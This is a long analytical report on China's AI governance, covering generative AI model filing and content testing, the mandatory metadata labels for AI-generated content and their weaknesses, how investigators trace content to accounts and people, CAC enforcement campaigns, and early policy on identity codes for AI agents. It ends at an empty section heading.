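Officials have tried to speed up the process. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to simplify model filing and reduce its cost to companies. Beijing's government has since introduced one-on-one guidance for applicants and says filings there now take two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is at the short end of ChinaTalk's range, but it covers only Beijing, whose officials have handled the most filings. Registration helps many small companies more, because it spares them the national review.

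Some companies can recover the money they spend on filing, because many local governments give rewards, research funding or cheap computing to companies that have completed it. Some of these programmes are worth hundreds of thousands of yuan or more. But they often exclude repeat applicants or small models, limit the total they pay out, or choose among competing applicants, so a start-up cannot count on them when it decides whether to file.

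Filing agents also raise doubts about the quality of the self-assessment, which is supposed to make a company examine its own model. A report that an outsider writes in three weeks may not do that. The test accounts reduce this problem because officials can question the model directly, and a polished report does not change its answers.

More established firms sell testing as well as paperwork. RealAI, a Chinese safety company, attacks customers' models to find weaknesses and monitors them after launch. BotSmart uses its own model to judge the output of others and offers tests of "ideological alignment". Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services. ChinaTalk argues that the filing gives these firms steadier demand than their Western counterparts, because Chinese companies must pass before they can launch, while much Western testing depends on voluntary spending or charitable grants.

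### Content and dangerous capabilities

The most serious criticism is that the tests focus on the content a model produces and largely ignore what it could help someone do. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns designing biological weapons, breaking into computer systems or escaping human control. A company could include a question about making a pathogen in its tests for terrorism or harm to health, but the standard does not require one. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese regulators rarely stress such risks, and that officials have responded little to leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests for them.

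This focus follows from the interim measures, which treat a chatbot mainly as a source of public content. A filing number is therefore evidence that a model's answers on politics, discrimination and similar subjects satisfied officials at the time, but it is little evidence that the model is safe in other respects. Some companies do further testing voluntarily. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, has said it uses NetEase to check for dangerous capabilities before release.

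A defender of the system could reply that the difficult part is already in place, since officials have access to unfiltered models before the public does and could add tests for dangerous capabilities without a new law. But they would need different testers, because someone who can recognise a forbidden view of Chinese history may not know whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

The present method would work even less well for AI systems that act on their own, because a keyword list cannot catch a harmful series of ordinary-looking payments or software commands. ChinaTalk's writer expects the CAC to do as it did with online platforms, making companies liable for the harm and leaving them to work out how to prevent it. Companies would then have a reason to pay firms such as RealAI to look for real failures, since a completed filing would not protect them from punishment.

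## Identifiers inside AI-generated content

A filing number identifies a service, but it stays on the service's website or app. Someone who receives an AI-generated video from a friend has no number to look up unless the file contains one. Since 1 September 2025, providers in China have had to put identifying data in the file.

This duty comes from two documents. The first is the labelling measures that the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued in March 2025, available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The second is GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), which gives the technical details. Unlike the GB/T standard for testing generative AI, it is mandatory. The Oxford China Policy Lab's article *Labelling AI-Generated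 Content in China* (2026) describes it as the first mandatory national standard on AI.

Rules from 2019 already required prominent labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning, and the deep synthesis provisions of 2023 distinguished visible labels from hidden ones. The 2025 documents added a fixed format. According to the CAC, they are meant to make clear which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from.

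### Visible and hidden labels

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. It must contain "AI" or the Chinese term for it, and a word for "generated" or "synthesised", although text may have a small "AI" corner mark instead. The standard sets the label's form for each type of content.

| Content | Explicit label | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or an "AI" corner mark at the start, at the end or within the text | Legible |
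| Image | Words on an edge or in a corner | Letters 5% as tall as the shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or a short-long, short-short rhythm (Morse code for "AI") | Normal speaking speed; clear rhythm |
| Video | Words on an edge or in a corner of the opening frame | 5%, as for images, for at least 2 seconds |
| Chat interface | Words that stay on screen | Legible |

On an image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the letters of the explicit label must be at least 54 pixels tall. If a service lets users download or export its content, the file must contain the explicit label too.

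Providers need explicit labels only where their service could confuse or mislead the public, but few services offered to the public fall outside the standard's list of typical cases. The list includes chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping, and generators of images, music and video, as well as any other service that creates or significantly alters content.

The implicit label is data in the file's metadata, the descriptive information at the head of a file, such as the time a photo was taken. Providers must add it whether or not the content could mislead anyone. It can exist only in a file, so text copied out of a chatbot loses it. The CAC did not require labels hidden in text itself or watermarks in images and sound, explaining that these were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The measures do encourage watermarks.

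### The fields in the metadata

The label consists of seven values in a field whose name must include "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. A file may contain only one such label.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | The item's status: 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the service that generated the item |
| ProduceID | The unique number that this service gave the item |
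| ReservedCode1 | Data the service may add to protect the label or the content |
| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform that distributed the item |
| PropagateID | The unique number that the platform gave the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Data the platform may add for protection |

The format is the same for every provider, so a platform can read a label from a company it has never dealt with. The platform also needs to know where in the file to look. A guide from August 2025 settles this for JPEG, PNG, GIF and other image files, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. (TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee.)

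The two reserved fields matter most for reliability, because anyone with suitable software can edit metadata and write another company's code into it. In the standard's example, the provider hashes the label and stores the result in ReservedCode1. The standard calls this a digital signature, but a plain hash offers little protection, since a forger can change the label and calculate a new hash. A true signature also uses a secret key that only the provider holds.

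If a label's signature doesn't also cover the picture, someone can copy the label and signature onto a different picture, and the signature will still pass verification. The standard lets each provider decide whether to use the field and, if so, what to protect and how.

### Building a provider's code

A provider may enter either its name or a code in the ContentProducer field. TC260 published the coding rules at the same time as the measures, according to Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Alibaba Cloud's customer manual, *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, explains the rules position by position and includes a sample label in encoded form, which contains the code 001191330106MA2CFLDG4R10001.

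| Position | In the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 00 | Version of the coding rules |
| 3 | 1 | An organisation (2 would be an individual) |
| 4 | 1 | The next 18 characters are a unified social credit code |
| 5–22 | 91330106MA2CFLDG4R | The organisation's unified social credit code |
| 23 | 1 | A generation service (2 would be distribution) |
| 24–27 | 0001 | The particular service or model |

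Most of the code is therefore the company's existing state-issued number. The first two digits of that number mark an enterprise registered with the market regulator, and 330106 stands for Hangzhou's Xihu district. The last character, R, is a check character, and the official formula gives R for the 17 characters before it.

Because the code uses this number, the CAC didn't need to create another register. Anyone who reads the code can look up the company in public business records, then search for its algorithm and model filings by company name. The code doesn't contain a filing number, so if the company has filed several models, the last four digits are the only clue to which one produced the file. It's possible that only the company knows which model a value such as 0001 refers to.

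### One record from generation to upload

Suppose a user of the service in Alibaba Cloud's sample generates a video, downloads it and posts it on a social media platform. The service fills in all seven fields when it creates the file. No platform has distributed the video at that point, so under the standard the service repeats its own details in the distributor's fields.

| Field | When the service creates the file | After upload |
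|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | 001191330106MA2CFLDG4R10001 | The same |
| ProduceID | LGg1FYm0Tj-s4Ek_qE1bIA | The same |
| ReservedCode1 | A long security string | The same |
| ContentPropagator | Same as ContentProducer | The platform's code, with 2 in position 23 |
| PropagateID | Same as ProduceID | The platform's number for the video |
| ReservedCode2 | Same as ReservedCode1 | The platform's own security data, if it adds any |

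The ProduceID has the format of a random 128-bit number, so it would contain no date, user name or model name. An investigator who wants to know who made the video has to take the number to the company, and this works only if the company kept a record linking it to an account. The real-name check then links the account to a person. On the distribution side, the PropagateID leads in the same way to the account that posted the video.

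If someone downloads the video and posts it on a second platform, that platform replaces the first platform's details with its own. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, explained why in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. A label listing every platform would make tracing easier but take more resources to transmit, store and process. The file therefore identifies where the video began and where it was last posted, and an investigator has to reconstruct the steps between from the platforms' own records.

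### What platforms must do

Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of each file that users upload. What they do next depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the post | Value of Label |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the user declares the content AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
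| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

Users must declare AI-generated content, and platforms must give them a way to do so and remind them. The platform labels declared content only as "may be" AI-generated because it has not verified the user's declaration.

In all three cases the platform adds to the metadata its own name or code and a number for the item. In the second and third, the new label can identify the platform but probably not the service that generated the content, since the platform has no record of that service. An investigator then has to start from the account that posted the item.

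The measures are less clear about how hard platforms must look for unlabelled content. OCPL describes active detection as a duty, and Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC*, which advertises detection software, also says platforms must detect AI content. But the measures only describe what a platform does after it detects something, and Yu writes that the CAC chose not to make detection compulsory because platforms' abilities vary. On Yu's reading, a platform that checks metadata and offers a declaration button has done most of what the measures require.

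Before listing an app, an app store must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if it does, check its labelling documents. Providers also submit labelling documents when they file their algorithms.

### Output without a visible label

Article 9 of the measures lets a provider supply content without an explicit label, such as a caption across a picture, if the user asks for this and the user agreement sets out the user's own labelling duties and responsibility. The provider must log who received the content and keep the log for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file, and a user who later publishes the content must declare that it is AI-generated and add an explicit label.

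The log lets the state trace a misleading picture back to a customer, but the provider may delete the log after six months, and the picture can circulate for years.

OCPL found that ByteDance handles these requests differently across its products. Dramart, its service for AI short dramas, explains the legal requirements to users who choose output without a watermark. Dreamina, its image and video generator, watermarks content for free users but not for paying ones. The measures do not prohibit charging for unmarked output, but doing so turns an exception meant for particular needs into a reason to subscribe, and gives users who don't want to pay a reason to remove the label themselves.

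### How labels get lost

Metadata is stored separately from the picture or sound, so a screenshot does not capture it. Editing software, file conversion and platforms that compress uploads may also remove it. Much of this loss is accidental, and it affects labels from honest providers as easily as labels that somebody wants to hide.

China's AI content-labelling measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Reporters still found label removal for sale on major shopping and social media sites, at prices from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, according to *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws, and experts told Xinhua that the penalties needed to be clearer.

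A digital watermark is harder to lose because it is made of small changes to the picture or sound itself. It can survive a screenshot or a change of format, though heavy compression or regenerating the image with another model can destroy it. A stronger watermark also does more visible damage to the picture, and customers using Alibaba Cloud's tool can choose the strength.

Watermarks also hold very little data: 32, 40 or 64 bits with the same tool, while the ProduceID alone takes up 128 bits in the sample label. A watermark this small can't replace the metadata, but it could hold a short number that leads to a full record in the provider's database. A platform would need the right software to read the mark and the provider's help to look up the record. Yu says the CAC will continue to develop watermarking and ways for platforms to recognise each other's implicit labels.

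A fingerprint is a compact description of an item that the provider calculates and can store outside the file. The provider then compares it with the description of a suspicious copy. Nobody can strip out a fingerprint stored this way, but heavy editing can prevent a match. The method finds only content from providers that keep a database and let others search it.

### Evidence on compliance

The largest figures come from the CAC. In February 2026, Yu reported that Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Baidu's Wenxin and other major services had labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and that platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. The totals show that large companies built the systems, but the compliance rate is unknown because Yu did not say how many items should have had labels.

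The 150 billion labelled items also include text, much of which probably never left a chat window. The services supplied just over one billion labelled files in the same period, and only those files can carry identifying metadata to another platform.

In a survey by TC260's secretariat one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels. Xinhua also reports that researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University claim it took 12 hours to trace responsibility in a cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, compared with an average of 72 before. The metadata is supposed to speed up tracing in this way, but the report gives one case and no method, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement.

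Independent observations are less favourable. In February 2026, after the CAC had begun pressing platforms about unlabelled AI content, a ChinaTalk researcher still found many unlabelled AI videos on the social media app Rednote (Xiaohongshu). The CAC later opened another campaign that covered labelling by AI apps. In early June, Zilan Qian, writing for OCPL, still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and WeChat.

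These observations show that unlabelled videos were easy to find, but not what share of AI content goes unlabelled, because neither researcher drew a random sample. We know of no study that measures how often labels appear or how many remain after reposting. A researcher could measure the latter fairly easily by uploading labelled files to each major platform, downloading them again and counting the remaining labels.

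Qian also cites a CAC campaign that removed 960,000 items in two months, and compares that number with the more than 130 million videos uploaded in China every day. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the removals included other kinds of content, and most of the videos presumably broke no labelling rule.

Weaknesses in detection software may explain why platforms miss so much AI-generated content once the metadata is gone. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% when AI had altered only part of a real image. In other tests, detectors trained on one model's images lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer models.

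Detectors also mistake human work for AI-generated content. Rednote and Weibo users complain that platforms have marked their writing this way, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that they drew it. A platform that lowers its threshold for "suspected" will catch more AI content but also wrongly mark more human work. The measures do not set an acceptable rate for either kind of error.

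### C2PA and the European rules

The main industry scheme for recording where content came from is C2PA, which OpenAI, Google and other companies have adopted voluntarily. Like the Chinese label, it puts provenance data in the file, but it includes a digital signature as standard, so software can check whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. The Chinese format makes this kind of protection optional, using a reserved field. C2PA can also keep a history of edits, whereas the Chinese label records only the generator and the last platform. The Chinese scheme's advantage is that the law requires both the generating service and the platform to take part. Under either scheme, a screenshot does not carry over the data embedded in the original file.

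The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format that makes it detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible, according to Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU*. Article 50, which contains this requirement, does not require the mark to identify the company behind the content. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, but the deadline for machine-readable marking is 2 December 2026. People who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, must label them visibly.

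Article 50 also does not prescribe fields like the five compulsory ones in the Chinese standard. The EU relies on a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), to explain how providers can comply. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) compares the code to hallmarks on silver, which have to survive cleaning and still be legible to a dealer. The code covers error rates and whether marks survive alteration in more detail than the Chinese standard, although OCPL notes that it sets no numerical thresholds.

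Neither system controls content made outside its reach. ByteDance's overseas video service Seedance 2.0 provides videos without a watermark by default, and users in China can access it through a VPN and post the videos domestically.

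## How the identifiers are joined, checked and enforced

An investigator tracing who is behind an AI-generated video has to connect records that several companies and agencies hold separately. Suppose someone uses a Chinese short-video platform to post a video of a flood that never happened. The example is hypothetical, but a CAC statement of September 2026 lists fake disaster scenes and rescue footage among the offences of accounts on Kuaishou, Douyin, WeChat and Rednote.

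The table shows how to trace a video file to a person, assuming a Chinese service generated the video and the file still has its metadata.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Who can obtain it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File to company | Provider's code, then the business register | The file; the market regulator | Anyone with the file | Labelling measures |
| Company to service | Filing entry | CAC | Anyone, for the public part | Algorithm and generative AI rules |
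| Video to its maker's account | Item number, account details, logs | Generating service | Police and state security | Cybersecurity Law, Articles 23 and 30 |
| Post to uploader's account | Item number, account details, login addresses | Platform | Police and state security | Articles 23, 26 and 30 |
| Account to subscriber | Phone number and identity document | Telecoms operator | Police and state security | Articles 26 and 30 |
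| Subscriber to person | Identity card record | MPS | Police | Resident Identity Card Law |

### Following the video

The first two steps use public information. The provider's code leads to the company's name in the business register, and the name leads to its filings with the CAC. A journalist with the original file could take both steps, but someone who has only watched the video in the app usually can't, because they don't have the file.

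The CAC's copy of the filing shows officials which department of the company to contact next. If the company has filed nothing, that may be a second violation, which officials can act on without knowing who made the video.

From this point the investigator needs companies' private records. The generating service looks up its item number to find the account that requested the video, and the platform looks up its own number to find the account that posted it. Both companies normally have a phone number for the account, which the telecoms operator can match to a subscriber. If the user registered with a state network certificate, the investigator would ask the state identity service instead.

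Login records offer another way to trace an account. The platform logs the IP address and time of each login, MIIT's records show which operator holds the address, and that operator's logs show which customer was using it. On mobile networks many customers can share one address at the same moment, so the operator may also need the port number to tell their connections apart.

The two accounts may belong to different people. Someone could have made the flood video for a short film and sent it to a friend, and a stranger could have reposted it as news. The records show which account did what and when, but the police still have to establish who knew that people would think the video was real.

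### How long the records last

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The State Council's Measures of 2000 originally required 60 days.

Each company's six months start when it records the event, so the logs expire at different times. If someone generates the flood video in January and posts it in August, the generating service may already have deleted its logs while the platform's are new. The investigator could still find the uploader, but might never learn who made the video. Platforms usually keep account details longer, since they need them for as long as the account exists.

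Article 49 also requires a platform that discovers prohibited content to stop transmitting it, preserve the relevant records and report to the authorities. This protects the evidence the platform holds, but it doesn't protect the generating service's logs until someone contacts that company.

### Who may demand the records

Article 30 requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when they lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes. The article, which CSET translates in full, does not mention a court order. The 2021 Data Security Law requires these agencies to follow strict approval procedures when they obtain data, but the approval can come from inside the agency. Under 2019 police rules on electronic evidence, the head of the unit handling the case approves a request, and the officer sends the company a written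 notice describing the data.

The amended Cybersecurity Law has no specific fine for refusing this help, but under the Data Security Law a company that refuses to hand over data can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Chinese platforms also depend on the same government for their permits, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate.

The CAC and other regulators can obtain records through inspections, and Article 51 requires operators to cooperate. Under Article 32, officials may use information they obtain while supervising cybersecurity only to protect cybersecurity.

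A private person, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video, cannot make the platform reveal the uploader. But if the victim sues the platform and it replies that a user posted the video, the court can order the platform to supply the user's name, contact details and network address.

The police can also check in advance whether companies could answer a request. Inspection rules from 2018 let them examine whether a company had made its police filing and was keeping registration details and logs. New measures replaced those rules on 1 October 2026. *Measures for Monitoring Inspections by Public Security Authorities of Cyberspace Security* (Mok, 2026) says they cover data processors and handlers of personal information as well as network operators. *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (USITO, 2026), a summary for American technology companies,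 adds that police may inspect online, remotely or on site, and may use penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

MLex's *China proposes broader police cybersecurity checks in draft revamp* (2025) reports that the draft of these measures would also have added reviews of recommendation algorithms. If that provision is in the final text, police could also inspect algorithms that companies have filed with the CAC.

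### How much is already joined

The rules on filings, real names and labels do not create a single database that holds the whole chain. In the flood case, the investigator gets the company's identity from public records and the subscriber's identity card record from the police ministry's own files. To link them, the investigator sends separate requests to the generating service, the platform and at least one telecoms operator. One company may be able to answer requests about both the video and the post, as ByteDance could if someone made the video with Doubao and posted it on Douyin.

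MIIT and the CAC each keep their own filings in a single system, so some records are in one place. Separate records are easy to match when they share a number. For example, a person's phone number can connect their accounts on dozens of platforms.

The police may have joined more data than these rules require. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in several places were building "Police Cloud" systems that linked many kinds of personal data to people's identity card numbers. Such a system could make some requests for data unnecessary, but it would include a platform's record of who generated a particular video only if the platform supplied that record.

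### Stores and platforms as enforcers

Most enforcement happens before any investigation, when hosts and app stores refuse services that lack the required numbers. App stores expanded their AI checks in 2026. Huawei added a special review of generative AI filings and labels to its app store, according to the CAC's July 2026 statement on its AI campaign. By September, Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also retesting samples of apps already in their stores.

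Local regulators use platforms in the same way. In 2025 Shanghai's cyberspace office directed Rednote, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD to remove unauthorised AI products and content, as TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports. The office had six targets, including unregistered AI services, tools that undress people in photographs, and unauthorised cloning of faces or voices. The platforms took down about 2,700 AI agents.

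Enforcement through app stores and platforms reaches far more services than officials could inspect, but these companies have little reason to accept a service whose filing status is unclear. A store loses almost nothing by rejecting a small app in that position, and may get into trouble for listing it. The rejected developer's dispute is with a private company, whereas a developer fined by the CAC can ask for an administrative review or sue, because the fine is a formal government decision.

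### Penalties

The amended Cybersecurity Law sharply raised the fines for platforms that fail to control content. Before 2026 the maximum was 500,000 yuan. The table gives the fines for companies, in yuan.

| Failure | First stage | If the company refuses to correct it | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and basic security | Warning; possible fine of 10,000–50,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 2–10 million |
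| Failing to stop, record or report prohibited content | Warning; possible fine of 50,000–500,000 | 500,000–2 million | 2–10 million |
| Failing to verify users | Order to correct | 50,000–500,000 | The same, with closure possible |
| Failing to file an algorithm | Warning and order to correct | 10,000–100,000, with updates suspended | The same |

The largest fines are for exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. A company that only deleted its logs too early would face a much smaller fine. An app store that knowingly keeps offering an app with malicious code or prohibited content faces the same fines as a platform. The managers directly responsible can also be fined, up to 1 million yuan in the worst cases. Article 73 allows lighter penalties, or none, where general penalty law provides for leniency.

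The first three rows come from the Cybersecurity Law and the last from the 2022 provisions on algorithms. The fines in those provisions are small partly because the CAC set them in an agency rule, and the State Council generally limits fines created in such rules to 100,000 yuan. The deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures refer to other laws for most penalties, although the latter also let officials suspend a service.

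A fine of 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large company. Removal from the app stores costs far more, and a store can remove an app in an afternoon.

### Campaigns and cases

The CAC enforces many of these rules through months-long campaigns it calls "Qinglang" (清朗, "clear and bright"). It announced the 2026 campaign on AI applications on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports that the CAC coordinated the campaign with the police ministry and other agencies.

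In June the CAC opened a channel for the public to report AI services through its hotline, 12377, and its reporting website. It accepts 14 categories of complaint, the first of which is failure to file or register a large model. Others include missing labels and poor security management of open-source models, according to the notice as reposted by the financial news site GMTEight (2026). Users can usually see whether an app displays a number, so they are reasonably well placed to report a missing one.

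The table compares the 2026 campaign with two earlier ones. The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the figures for unlabelled content come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

| Campaign | Products dealt with | Accounts penalised | Items removed |
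|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse, first phase, April–June 2025 | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 960,000 |
| Unlabelled AI content, reported February 2026 | No figure | 13,421 | Over 543,000 |
| AI applications, first phase, April–July 2026 | Over 14,000 | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million |
| AI applications, second phase, to 2 September 2026 | Over 2,400 | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million |

In the first phase of 2026, the CAC dealt with four times as many products as in the first phase of 2025. It also took down over 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets. The increase in products may reflect tougher enforcement, but there were also many more AI products to find, and the CAC may have counted them differently.

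The CAC listed missing filings first among its targets for that phase, ahead of weak moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels. It did not say how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing. By 30 June companies had completed only 1,586 generative AI filings and registrations in total, so most of the 14,000 probably had no number of their own. Many may not have needed one, because the 14,000 included agents that people had built on platforms whose models were already filed.

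The second phase and its published cases concentrated on content. One group of accounts had rewritten classic novels with AI to attract viewers, and another had put celebrities' faces into kissing videos. Only one group of cases concerned AI products themselves, and in it several platforms had hosted agents with pornographic descriptions or conversations. The CAC masked most of the names, so outsiders cannot follow a case through the registers to see which identifier, if any, led officials to the offender. The clearest published example of enforcement over filings is still the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps from one store in July 2023.

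### Where a trace ends

A file from a foreign service may have no Chinese label, and the company behind it may have filed nothing in China. If someone posts the file on a Chinese platform, investigators can still trace the uploader's account. To find out where the file came from, they need help from the foreign company, which has no general duty to answer a Chinese police request. A request to an American company would normally go through the two governments' legal assistance agreement, which can take months.

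Chinese law extends further abroad than the police can easily enforce it. According to the Library of Congress, the amended Cybersecurity Law has a wider reach outside China. Article 77 now covers anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity, and in severe cases the police ministry can freeze their assets. The ministry's draft cybercrime law would also cover Chinese citizens living abroad and foreign companies that serve users in China. These provisions matter most to companies with staff or money in China. For other companies, the practical measure is Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Law, under which the authorities get prohibited foreign content blocked.

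The labelling rules apply to companies that provide a service, so a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can produce a video that has no provider's code or item number and appears in no company's logs. Downloads of MiniCPM, a Chinese family of small models, had passed 38 million by July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. These models are not mainly for making video, but the figure gives an idea of how many copies can be in circulation. Officials can put pressure on the sites that distribute models and data, as they did when they removed the nine datasets, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

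Tracing can fail at the last steps if someone uses a borrowed identity, even when every record is genuine. An investigator may notice that the records don't match, for example when a subscriber lives in one province and all the logins come from another. The draft cybercrime law targets suppliers of anonymous SIM cards and bank accounts (Caixin, *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains*, 2026). The CAC's July 2026 draft would require "dynamic verification" of account information (Mok, *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*, 2026).

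More frequent checks of an owner's identity do not show who is operating the account. In the 2026 campaign the CAC penalised accounts that promoted AI "hosting" software, which runs social media accounts and writes comments as if a person were doing it. The owner of a hosted account could pass every identity check without ever seeing its posts.

### Accountability and its costs

Supporters of the system argue that rules work only when someone in particular has to answer for breaking them. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who warned about shell companies, told state media that responsibility for cybersecurity used to stop at the platform, company or post but now reaches individuals too (Huanqiu, 2026). He expects this to make companies improve their procedures and train their staff. Fang Yu, writing on the same news site, describes content control as a complete process of prohibitions, patrols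 by platforms and intervention by regulators. Fang welcomes the amended law's heavier liability for platforms that neglect their part.

The argument is strongest for the first half of the trace, from the content to the company. A family deceived by a fake rescue appeal gains a lot if officials can name the company whose service made it, and this exposes nobody's private life because the company's name was already public.

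The second half of the trace involves private people, and its protections are weaker. The police approve their own requests for data. The Personal Information Protection Law requires state agencies to notify people when handling their data, unless notice would obstruct the agency's duties. Article 74 provides for disciplinary action against officials who misuse information they obtained while supervising cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch objects that officials could use the broad offences in the draft cybercrime law to punish lawful speech. That objection is more serious when no judge reviews the data requests first. Requiring a judge's approval for the steps that identify a person would leave the company half of the trace unchanged.

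Each layer also adds a store of personal data that can leak. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they said were records of a billion people from a Shanghai police database, and reporters who phoned people listed in the sample confirmed some details. Under the amended law, a company whose neglect causes a large leak can be fined millions of yuan. A government agency that fails to protect its network faces an order to correct the problem, and the staff responsible face discipline.

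Enforcement can create sensitive records. Douyin, Weibo and other platforms have expanded their databases of faces and voiceprints to catch impersonators. These databases help protect people from deepfakes, but if the data leaks, people can't change their faces as they would a password.

Both the fines and the loss of anonymity affect speech. The Cybersecurity Law penalizes platforms for leaving prohibited content up but not for deleting lawful content. A platform that can't tell whether a flood video is real therefore risks less by deleting it. A resident who films a real flood may see the video disappear, and may hesitate to post the next one from an account that the police can trace to them.

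## Identity codes for AI agents in China

Tracing a post to a person through platform records depends on that person having done the posting, which is less certain when people use AI agents. If a phone assistant orders a meal, the platform's logs show the owner's account and login address, just as they would if the owner had tapped the screen. In 2026 China began giving agents separate identities so that logs could also show which software acted and which company is behind it.

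The plan is based on two documents, neither of which requires companies to register agents. The first is a policy paper that the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, issued on 8 May 2026. Its title is usually translated as the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The second is GB/Z 185-2026, a series of technical documents on how agents identify themselves and work together.

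### The Implementation Opinions

The Opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). This definition covers a phone assistant that books hotels and software that schedules factory work. It probably does not cover the chatbot personas that Doubao and Qwen withdrew in July, since most of them could talk but not act.

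Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation of the Opinions. Half of their 38 numbered items describe uses that the government wants to encourage, from crop advice to court paperwork. The Opinions also support the State Council's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the Opinions are mainly for governments, state-owned companies and large platforms, which need rules for pilots, and expects legislation to follow (*Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an English digest).

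Item 4 tells officials to "explore" platforms where developers register agents, give them digital identities and declare what they can do. Other people could then search for an agent and look up its developer, deployment, interface protocols and compliance certifications. In Chinese policy documents, "explore" usually means an experiment that the government has not yet committed to.

Item 6 divides decisions into three classes: those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. An agent may not go beyond what its user authorised, and users keep the right to know about its autonomous decisions and to overrule them. The Opinions don't assign particular actions to these classes, so for now developers do. A developer might let an assistant compare hotels by itself but require it to ask before paying for one.

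Under item 7, officials should explore blockchain and similar technology to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key uses. This is separate from issuing codes, which identify agents but do not record what they do.

### Filing in sensitive sectors

Some accounts of the Opinions describe filing as a new duty for agents in sensitive sectors. In its commentary, for example, Geopolitechs expects these sectors to face filing requirements, testing and recalls.

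The text itself is weaker. Item 11 directs the cyberspace authorities and sector regulators to decide which uses of agents are permissible in "sensitive sectors and key industries", and then to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards. It doesn't list the sectors or set a procedure, a deadline or a penalty. A policy document of this rank cannot create a fine, so regulators need another legal basis to punish a company for not filing.

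In some fields, Chinese regulators already require an approval or filing. Software that diagnoses disease from medical scans needs approval as a medical device, and a public chatbot needs a generative AI filing whether or not it can also act as an agent. In other fields, regulators would have to write new rules.

Item 3 is the best indication of where those rules will come first, because it supports mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, prints the Chinese text beside its own translation, and that text lists the same four fields. But item 11 does not refer to item 3's list, so regulators could define sensitive sectors differently.

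For entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform and industry rules. Local governments have begun to work on this division. In October 2026 Beijing published ten measures on agents, including one to explore supervision by class and level of risk, according to *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) in 科技日报, the science ministry's daily newspaper.

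### The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026

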